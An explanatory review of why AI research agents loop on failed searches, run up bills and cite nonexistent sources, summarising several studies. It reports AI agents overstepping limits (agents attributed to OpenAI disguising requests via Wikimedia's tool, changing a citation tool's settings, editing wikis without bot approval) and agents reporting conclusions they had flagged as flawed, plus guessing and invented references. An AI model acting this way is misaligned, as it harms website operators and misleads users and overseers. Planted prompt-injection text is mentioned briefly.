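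A slow loop can be expensive because the agent's cached history may expire between steps. 24tv.ua's *Розробник втратив тисячі доларів, залишивши ШІ-помічника працювати на всю ніч*, a Ukrainian news story about a developer's Reddit post, describes an automated job that ran Claude Code, a programming agent, every half hour with no proper stopping condition. The cache lasted five minutes, so each run had to store about 800,000 tokens of history again, which costs much more than reading them from a live cache. The developer reported a bill of $6,000. The story is weak evidence for that sum, since it also mentions thousands of requests a minute, but the same problem could plausibly affect any agent that pauses long enough between steps for its cache to expire.

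Splitting the work among sub-agents can reduce the number of tokens processed, because each one re-reads only its own history. On the same assumptions, four sub-agents taking 10 steps each process 740,000 tokens, less than a third of what one agent needs for 40 steps. But if all four run the same searches, the user pays for 740,000 tokens and gets what one agent could have found with 185,000. In practice, systems with several agents tend to do more work in total, and Anthropic's token figures imply that they use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

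### Lost answers and runaway bills

Repeated results can fill the context window before the agent answers. In the example above, the input would reach 200,000 tokens at step 66. In Liu and Zhu's tests, Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38% of the questions, overwhelmingly because its window overflowed. Search snippets made up 85% of the text in the window. In many of these runs, the agent had already retrieved a document from which it could have worked out the answer. The unanswered questions were also harder than average for the other five agents, so looping was probably not the only cause.

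The best-documented runaway bills come from agents doing work other than research. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project while he was travelling. The agent kept reviewing the same data in a loop. Albergotti had set no limit on automatic payments, so OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day. The total came to just under $500, and he got no refund.

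Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a company's accounting agent that made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside software in under an hour, which ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. A research agent with a cap on its tool calls could not do this, and users who pay a flat subscription don't pay for the extra calls, so the risk falls mainly on people who run their own agents and pay for each call.

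### Websites, permissions and planted text

Every search and fetch also uses someone else's server. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, gives the most specific account of the load agents can cause in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It believes that agents operated by OpenAI sent millions of automated requests to its public interfaces and crawled millions of pages. The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May 2026.

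That account doesn't show that the agents were in search loops. They may have been collecting data in bulk, which can produce as many requests without repeating any. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026), published earlier in the year, attributes the growth in automated traffic largely to crawlers gathering material to train AI models. At the time, the foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests because they came from crawlers that broke its rules. It is unknown how much of the load on websites comes from research agents, let alone looping ones.

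An agent that cannot reach a page may also look for another way to get it. The agents that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI tried and failed to fetch data from other websites through the foundation's public note-taking tool, which would have made the requests appear to come from Wikimedia. Agents also changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently for the same purpose, and edited wikis without seeking the approval that bots need, though almost all of those edits were in test areas. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It does not know what the agents were trying to reach, so it is only an inference that blocked searches led to this behavior.

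Each extra page an agent reads also increases the risk that it will encounter text someone has planted to manipulate it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) ranks this type of attack among the leading threats to AI applications.

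## Why does an agent keep searching when the results are useless?

Agents usually recognise useless results, but most don't act on that judgment. Zhang and colleagues showed this by deliberately breaking a search tool and recording separately how agents judged its results and what they did next. Other researchers point to training that rewards only a correct final answer, context windows crowded with irrelevant text, and questions with no findable answer. However, searching longer often works, so an agent that always gave up early would miss answers.

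### A search tool broken on purpose

Zhang and colleagues gave agents two-hop questions, which need facts from two documents. For example, to say where a newspaper's founder was born, an agent must first find out who the founder was. The questions came from HotpotQA, a standard test set. Each had its own ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent could search these paragraphs, look up a keyword in an article or give its answer. It could take at most eight actions, and a question still unanswered after the eighth counted as wrong. The basic instructions didn't mention the limit or the penalty.

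When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection instead of an error message, so only the content showed that something was wrong. The researchers ran the questions under six patterns:

- The tool always worked.
- It failed every time.
- It failed once, then recovered.
- It failed twice, then recovered.
- It failed three times, then recovered.
- It worked twice, then failed every time.

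If an agent stops using a tool after the first bad result, it misses the answers it could have found once the tool recovered. But if the tool stays broken, an agent that never gives up uses its whole budget on it.

The seven agents were three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B), the larger Qwen3-32B, Search-R1 (a small model trained to search), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most were given 300 questions, and Sonnet 5 was given 100.

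To find out how an agent judged each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked on the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the run. On another copy, they asked the three small models to estimate their chance of success if they carried on and if they answered at once. They compared these judgments and estimates with what the agent did next.

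### Correct judgments, no change of course

Wherever the researchers recorded agents' judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most judged useful results differently. When they first saw a paragraph with the necessary facts, four of the models called it useful 77–98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1 was an exception, calling 89% of a working tool's results useless too.

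Yet after results were judged useless five times in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The other 170 forced answers were wrong. The experiment gave wrong answers and missing answers the same score of zero, and it gave no credit for reporting that the search had failed. A user may prefer such a report to an unsourced answer with a 40% chance of being right.

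An agent might rate its results as useless and still estimate that the next search will succeed. The three small models differed in this respect. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering at once, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated it. Even when its own estimates favoured answering, Llama-3.1-8B answered only about 5% of the time (32 of 595 cases), and Qwen2.5-7B about 11% (267 of 2,443). The models reported these estimates themselves, so the estimates may not reflect what determined the next action.

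### Separating evidence from elapsed time

If an agent stops more often after five useless results than after two, it may be responding to the evidence or merely to the passing of time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. Suppose two runs have each produced five results, which the agent judged as follows:

| Run | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 |
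|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Useless | Useless | Useless | Useless | Useless |
| B | Useless | Useful | Useless | Useless | Useless |

The latest result is useless in both, but the case against the tool is stronger in run A. The time-matched contrast, Δ, measures whether the agent is more likely to stop there:

Δ = *P*(answer | history like A) − *P*(answer | history like B)

The researchers calculated this difference at each step from the third result to the sixth and took a weighted average. If an agent answers in 40 of 100 runs like A and 10 of 100 like B, Δ is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30. If it always answers after the fifth result, regardless of what it has found, it answers in every run of both kinds, so Δ is 0. An agent that waits until its last action to answer also scores 0.

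Δ was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.02, for all four open models that the researchers could measure this way. A negative value can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has more to answer with. The researchers therefore estimated how each further judgment that a result was useless changed the probability of answering, while allowing for earlier useful evidence. In the three small models, each such judgment lowered that probability by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised it.

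### Telling an agent to stop, and making it stop

Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies. The percentages below are correct answers, averaged over the six patterns.

| Remedy | Δ across models | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 to −0.02 | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
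| Permission and a stated budget | −0.20 to 0.00 | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 to +0.09 | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Permission, budget and a price per call | −0.19 to +0.09 | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| A visible count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | Not tested |
| A rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 to +0.37 | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
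| Stated budget and enforced rule | +0.19 to +0.27 | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

Letting Qwen3-8B answer from memory made it stop sooner, but often too soon. When the tool recovered after three failures, the model had already answered 55% of the questions without seeing a real result.

Telling the models their action budget and showing how many actions remained improved success for all four. But when the tool was failing, the small models still gave 51–79% of their answers on their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the number of searches roughly doubled, but success did not improve. Raising the search limit for an agent like this would therefore add searches without improving its success.

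Under the stated rule, agents were supposed to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. The search penalty was 0.05 points per search, compared with 1 point for a correct answer. With this penalty, the small models still answered at the deadline, as they had with the budget alone.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded better to both the stated rule and the price. When its tool always failed, it answered 56.5% of questions with the rule in its instructions and 98.5% with the price. Across all six patterns, on the same 200 questions, its success rate was 51.8% unaided, 56.1% with the stated rule, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the price. The runs with the stated rule and the price had an advantage because they also included fixes for badly formatted answers. With the price, the model answered about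 as often whether or not the evidence justified stopping.

To make the count visible, the harness wrote each judgment and the running total into the conversation and prompted the agent to weigh continuing to search against answering. Δ stayed negative. Qwen2.5-7B's success nearly doubled, but only because it began stopping early regardless of the evidence.

With the enforced rule, the harness withdrew the search and lookup actions after five results in a row were judged useless, so the agent could only answer. Δ was bound to be positive because the harness made the decision. The rise in success of 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 is more informative. When the tool always failed, Haiku's success went from 0% to 38%. Doubling the budget did not change the stopping point. Where the tool worked or recovered within three failures, 18 of 20 comparisons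 ruled out a loss of more than five points.

The researchers tried having the harness judge results with a simple word check instead of asking the model. The check counted a result as useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's main words appeared near its start. Overall, it worked about as well as asking the model. But when the useless results were on the question's own subject, the word check led to lower success rates for all three small models. Qwen3-8B, for example, succeeded 14% of the time with the word check and 19% with the model's judgment.

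An agent might keep searching because stopping means giving up, so Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a slower backup search that always worked. The two Qwen3 models usually switched to it promptly. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

### How far the finding extends

Claude Sonnet 5 did better without help than the others. Its judgments were missing for most runs, so the researchers compared runs by when the tool had actually failed. On that measure, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after an unbroken series of failures, while Haiku was no more likely to. Sonnet 5 still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success on a permanently failing tool from 40% to 51%, but Sonnet 5's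 average gain over the six patterns was only 2.2 points, which could be chance.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. It made Qwen3-32B quicker to stop searching but no better at judging when to stop. When the tool always failed, the model answered 97% of questions in reasoning mode, up from 11% without it. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model in reasoning mode answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

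The main finding held on 300 new questions and on a separate fact-checking task. It also held when the failed results were about the right subject. Agents then judged fewer of the results useless (84–97%), and they answered somewhat more often after making five such judgments (on 2–23% of questions).

But the experiment used a collection of ten paragraphs, whereas on the web a new query can always reach new pages. Most of the models were small, the failures were artificial, and eight actions is a tenth of what Google expects in a typical Gemini Deep Research task. The experiment shows that an agent can judge its results correctly and carry on anyway, but not how often this causes loops in commercial research agents. Sonnet 5's results suggest that newer models may carry on in this way less often.

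### Flaws noted and left in place

Agents also fail to act on their own judgments in work well beyond document research. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave eight combinations of model and harness 100 tasks each, based on published scientific papers. The agents had to form a hypothesis, review the literature, write code, run experiments, report the results and check their own report. In 660 of the 800 analyses (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw during its self-review but still reported the unrevised conclusion.

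In one run, on forecasting heating and cooling load, the agent diagnosed a broken baseline that a one-line change would have fixed. It did not fix the baseline, and it opened its abstract with the wrong claim. Fei and colleagues point out that a self-review only adds text unless something in the system requires the report to change. They did not test such a requirement, but the rule enforced in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a small example.

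The 82.5% figure comes from an AI judge that could open each run's logs, code and data. The judge agreed well with human experts on 50 runs (κ = 0.75 across all types of failure), but Fei and colleagues are less confident in its labels for the group of failures that includes this one, because people also find that group harder to label.

A mismatch between judgment and action can also make a model use tools too little. *From Knowing to Acting*, a 2026 benchmark, includes tasks that always require an outside tool. On these tasks, the percentage of cases in which the standard version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly was 42.58 points higher than the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. For the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points. Reasoning therefore helped models start using tools they had judged necessary, though it did not help Qwen3-32B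 decide when to abandon a broken one.

### The cost of a correct answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* measures over-searching by the number of tokens an agent uses for each correct response. The formula for tokens per correctness (TPC) is

TPC = Σ(*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / number of correct responses

where, for each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* is the number it reads and *s* is the number of searches. The weights approximate commercial prices, with a token read costing a quarter as much as a token written and a search costing as much as 500 written tokens.

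Suppose an agent answers ten questions and gets six right. For each question it writes 2,000 tokens, reads 20,000 and searches four times. If each token read counts as a quarter of a token written and each search counts as 500 tokens, the weighted total per question is 2,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 9,000. TPC is the total for all ten questions divided by the number of correct answers, or 90,000 / 6 = 15,000. If the agent searches eight times and reads 40,000 tokens per question but still gets six right, the weighted total per question is 16,000 and TPC rises to about 26,700. Harder questions also raise TPC, so a higher TPC is a sign of over-searching only when the questions stay the same.

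Half of the test's 1,188 questions were unanswerable, and the model was marked correct on those if it declined to answer. The researchers gradually raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and levelled off at about seven, while TPC kept rising. Setting the model to reason harder also raised TPC, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

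The deep research version of o4-mini used 38,900 tokens per correct response, about 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. The gap is partly because many of the questions were short factual ones that didn't need a research agent, such as where the last football World Cup took place.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, a correct answer earns the same after twenty searches as after two. Searching often helps, so the model learns to search, but nothing teaches it when to stop.

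*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that, by the fiftieth training step, had almost stopped answering anything without searching. As training continued, the share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about half.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the reward. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model by rewarding only correct final answers. In 23.36% of its runs, the model repeated an identical query, sent an invalid one or didn't search. They trained another copy in two stages, rewarding it first for retrieving text that contained the answer and later for answering correctly. The share of faulty runs fell to 6.96%. Both figures include invalid queries and runs with no search, so they don't show how much repetition alone fell.

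Rewarding only the answer can also make an agent stop searching too early. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Search-R1, which was trained this way, made both errors. When its tool always failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites the SeekBench test, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

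Tang and colleagues tried to reduce useless searches by giving the model a fixed penalty for every search, but the model began avoiding searches it needed. Its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. The model was also learning to answer more questions from memory (12.7% at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300), so the right number of searches kept changing.

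Their method, SAAS, adjusts the penalty to the question. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question carries a penalty. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty for a run with *N* searches is

α · max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ)

where *N*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest searches in any successful attempt and α sets the size of the penalty. If the attempts are inconclusive, there is no penalty. The penalty applies only to runs with a fully correct answer, so the model cannot gain by guessing instead of searching. It also starts only after the model has learned to search well. When the researchers applied it from the beginning, accuracy on a three-billion-parameter model fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

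The table compares SAAS with HiPRAG, the most accurate rival method on average, over seven sets of questions.

| Model size | Method | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 |
| 3 billion parameters | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| 7 billion parameters | HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| 7 billion parameters | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |

On the larger model, SAAS cut the number of searches by more than half, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Redundant searches, those made after the model had enough evidence, fell to 6.3% of the total, compared with 19.5% for HiPRAG. But these questions needed only one or two searches, and SAAS has not been tested on runs with dozens. It also treats a search as unnecessary if the model could have answered from memory, but a user who wants a cited report needs the agent to find sources for those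 answers too.

### Evidence lost in a crowded context window

An agent may also keep searching because the useful part of its history has become hard to find or has dropped out of the context window. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined several open research agents on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts. One agent received the full text of ten pages for every query, and its runs often overflowed the window. Another summarised every page before adding it to its history, and almost all its failures came from using up its allowance of tool calls.

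Yen and colleagues built an alternative called SLIM. It separates searching from fetching, so the agent opens only the pages it chooses and reads just the most relevant part of each. At regular intervals, the model replaces its whole history with a summary. Using OpenAI's o3, SLIM answered 56% of the BrowseComp questions, eight percentage points more than the best of the other open systems, and made only a sixth to a quarter as many tool calls.

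This shows that tidier histories can make searching more efficient, but not that crowding causes loops. SLIM changed the tools as well as the history, and Yen and colleagues did not count repeated searches separately. In the VLDB example, a larger window helped the agent use what it had found but did not end its loop. Crowding also cannot explain much of Zhang and colleagues' result, because their runs had only eight actions and the models could still judge each result correctly.

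### Questions with no findable answer

When a question has no answer, every search fails, and the agent has to decide what the failures mean. Having a search tool seems to make this harder. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which they correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. They did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

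Models declined to answer more often when the search results indicated that there was no answer. That helps with a well-known unsolved problem, but few pages record that a particular thing does not exist. An agent looking for the made-up *Lamps of the Skerrin Coast* would have to infer that it does not exist from repeated failed searches, and the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment rarely stopped because of such an inference.

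*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found a similar imbalance on a wider range of tasks. On average, agents were 21 percentage points better at completing tasks they should complete than at declining tasks they should decline. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, scoring 91.7% on the first kind and 43.6% on the second. Agents found it about one and a half times as hard to notice that information was missing as to notice that their tools could not do the job.

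### When persistence pays

A search that has failed several times may still succeed. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variance in BrowseComp scores, which is the best-known evidence for letting agents work longer. This correlation does not show that giving any particular agent more tokens would improve its answers by that much. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7.

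In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues estimated how many of their six agents' correct answers would survive a limit on searches. For each question an agent had answered correctly, they checked when it first retrieved a document containing enough information for the answer. A limit of 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of the correct answers, depending on the agent, and a limit of 40 would have kept 97–99.8%. These are upper bounds, since an agent forced to stop early might not use its evidence as well.

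The enforced rule can also stop an agent just as its tool starts working again. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, the tool recovered only after five failures, which was when the rule took effect. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% without the rule to 19.7% with it. The researchers had chosen the threshold of five for tools that recovered within three failures, and a different source might need a higher one.

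Software outside the model can also redirect or extend a search. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) lets the agent continue while it is still finding new documents. If the agent stops finding them while important parts of the question remain uncovered, the controller prompts it to try another approach before stopping becomes an option. *HALT* (2026) uses a separate model to check whether the evidence is complete. A seven-billion-parameter agent stopped before passing that check on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions in three test sets, so making that agent search longer would often have been more useful than stopping it.

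## Why does an agent that can search still cite sources that do not exist?

A language model writes a reference by predicting one likely piece of text at a time, so it can cite a source that does not exist. The agent's software may not check the reference against the search results. Rao and colleagues tested ten commercial systems and found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses each system cited were dead and had no copy in a web archive. Two of the systems were research agents, and one had the highest rate while the other had one of the lowest.

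### How a model invents a reference

Suppose a user asks a model without search for a book about the lighthouses around Skerrin Point. The model might start with a plausible surname, then add a title that suits the subject, such as *Lamps of the Skerrin Coast*, a year that suits the title, and a publisher that suits both. Each piece is likely given the ones before it, but the model never looks the book up in a catalogue. If the user asks for a link, the model produces one the same way, combining a publisher's domain name with a path in the usual format.

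Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT had the right university and nearly the right subject, so its answer would be the hardest of the three to doubt.

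Invented references often have real parts. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which Rao and colleagues review, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The fabricated article citations always named real journals, and 18% of them included a link, compared with 5% of the genuine ones.

### Training that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues trace these inventions to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They prove that it would learn to produce some falsehoods even if the collection had no errors. The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. For the easier task, half the statements come from the collection and half are random falsehoods, and a statement passes as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The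 error rates on the two tasks are related by

*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

where *e* is the share of the model's output that is false and *m* is the share of statements it misclassifies. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could plausibly write. For the statements that pass as true, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training text.

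If the collection never mentions a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model can tell right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, *m* is 0.5 and the error rate is at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 0.995 − δ. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so the model will almost always give a wrong date. Later training can teach it to avoid this by answering "I don't know" much more often than the training text would suggest, which makes δ large.

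The theory predicts more errors on facts that appear rarely in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. References fit this prediction less well. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models often invent references even though most publications appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other works' bibliographies. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

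References on rarer topics also seem more likely to be fabricated. In another study from the review by Rao and colleagues, Linardon and others found that 28–29% of references on two less-studied mental health conditions were fabricated, compared with 6% of references on major depression.

The second stage is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model useful and truthful. They usually judge the model by its test scores, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

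Suppose a test requires ten references. The model can reliably give six and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other four correctly. If it guesses all four, it will add one correct reference and three wrong ones on average.

| Points lost for each wrong reference | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it leaves four blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | −2 | 6 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a poor guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests adopt such penalties and state them in the question.

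In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The wrong-answer figures below are differences between published scores, so they could be off by a point.

| Model | Correct, without the check | Correct, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
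|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed at least a third of each model's wrong answers, and about two thirds for three of the four. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, all four models scored better with the check.

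Stating the penalty did not stop the guessing, though. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

The main reply to this argument is that test scores are only one of the rewards for guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument alongside another explanation, training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If so, fairer tests would leave much of the incentive to guess in place. The experiment shows that accuracy scores count against one remedy, but it can't settle this question because it doesn't show that developers have rejected remedies for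 that reason. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test with a stated penalty is unlike ordinary use.

Some researchers argue instead that no model can be free of hallucination, whatever behavior its training rewards. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to any other question. That program would never invent anything, but it would be of little use for research.

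If either the test-score account or the human-ratings account is right, changing the reward should change the behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

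### When a familiar name switches off refusal

Models often decline to answer, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small open models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into many simpler signals, and looked for signals that were active almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones. One signal responded to known names of all four types and another to unknown ones, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

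Changing these signals changed the answers. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" signal made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, and removing it made the model decline much less often. When asked about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the model normally declined, but it invented details when the researchers strengthened the "known" signal. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

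Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer, but a signal that marks a name as familiar suppresses this default. The signal can misfire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The model then produces a plausible answer.

In one such misfire, the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Signals for a known answer were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by a less well-known researcher. In the Karpathy case, the model attributed a real paper to the wrong person, but a model that has started to answer and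 has no suitable real title could invent one in the same way.

These experiments used small or now outdated models without search, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation. Still, they suggest that a model can have information about what it doesn't know and fail to use it. An earlier study of invented references also suggests this. According to Rao and colleagues, models in that study gave inconsistent author lists for papers they had made up but accurate lists for real ones.

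### What search changes

Search greatly reduces made-up citations when the model only has to choose from the sources it is given. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models received a set of paper records and had to cite about ten of them. At most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the records. The rate was 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for GPT-5.

A research agent may find no source for a claim that its report needs, or the source may have dropped out of its context window. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. An agent could then come to cite a nonexistent source in at least four ways, some of which have stronger evidence than others.

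**Writing from memory** is the best-supported explanation. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and others of systems that retrieve documents before answering. In up to 57% of citations, the model had written the statement from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. Those documents were real, so the study shows that models write from memory even when they have sources, but not that this leads them to invent sources. The OPPO team found that fabrication, the most common failure in its reports, correlated with gathering too little information. This suggests that thin search results make the problem worse, though the finding covers invented data as well as invented references.

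An agent may cite a source that does not exist because it rebuilds the address instead of copying it. Suppose the harbour board's 1935 report is at an address ending in "reports/1935". An agent that wants the previous year's report might write "reports/1934", even if the board filed that one somewhere else. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents blend patterns from the pages they retrieve into plausible addresses that don't work. This is conjecture, because they worked from finished reports, and testing the idea would mean checking each cited address against the agent's trace.

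**Sub-agents may pass on errors.** If a sub-agent garbles or invents a title in its summary, the lead agent may be unable to tell it from a real one. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may compound over many retrieval steps, but this too is conjecture. Zhan and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of agents' actions built on an earlier false claim. This is a reason to doubt that passed-on errors are a leading cause of citations to nonexistent sources, though the figure covers all kinds of action.

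A request for a fixed number of references may lead an agent to invent some, though this is also conjecture. If a user asks for 20 references and the agent has found 12, a list of 12 visibly fails the request, while a list with eight invented references added may pass. The scoring example above suggests that a model trained on such tests would fill the gaps. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, the agent that cited the most addresses had the highest rate of untraceable ones, but that is a comparison between systems and doesn't show how one system responds to different instructions.

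### How many cited addresses have no trace

Rao and colleagues used reports and answers that other researchers had collected for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They automatically requested each cited URL, then searched the Wayback Machine for copies of the dead ones. The paper reports a total of 53,090 URLs from ten systems, but the figures for those systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the dataset.

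| System | Addresses | Dead | No archived copy | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| **OpenAI deep research** | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
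| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research** | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two research agents are in bold. Together, 10.7% of their addresses had no archived copy, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that did a single round of search. This comparison overstates the problem for research agents in general, because Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

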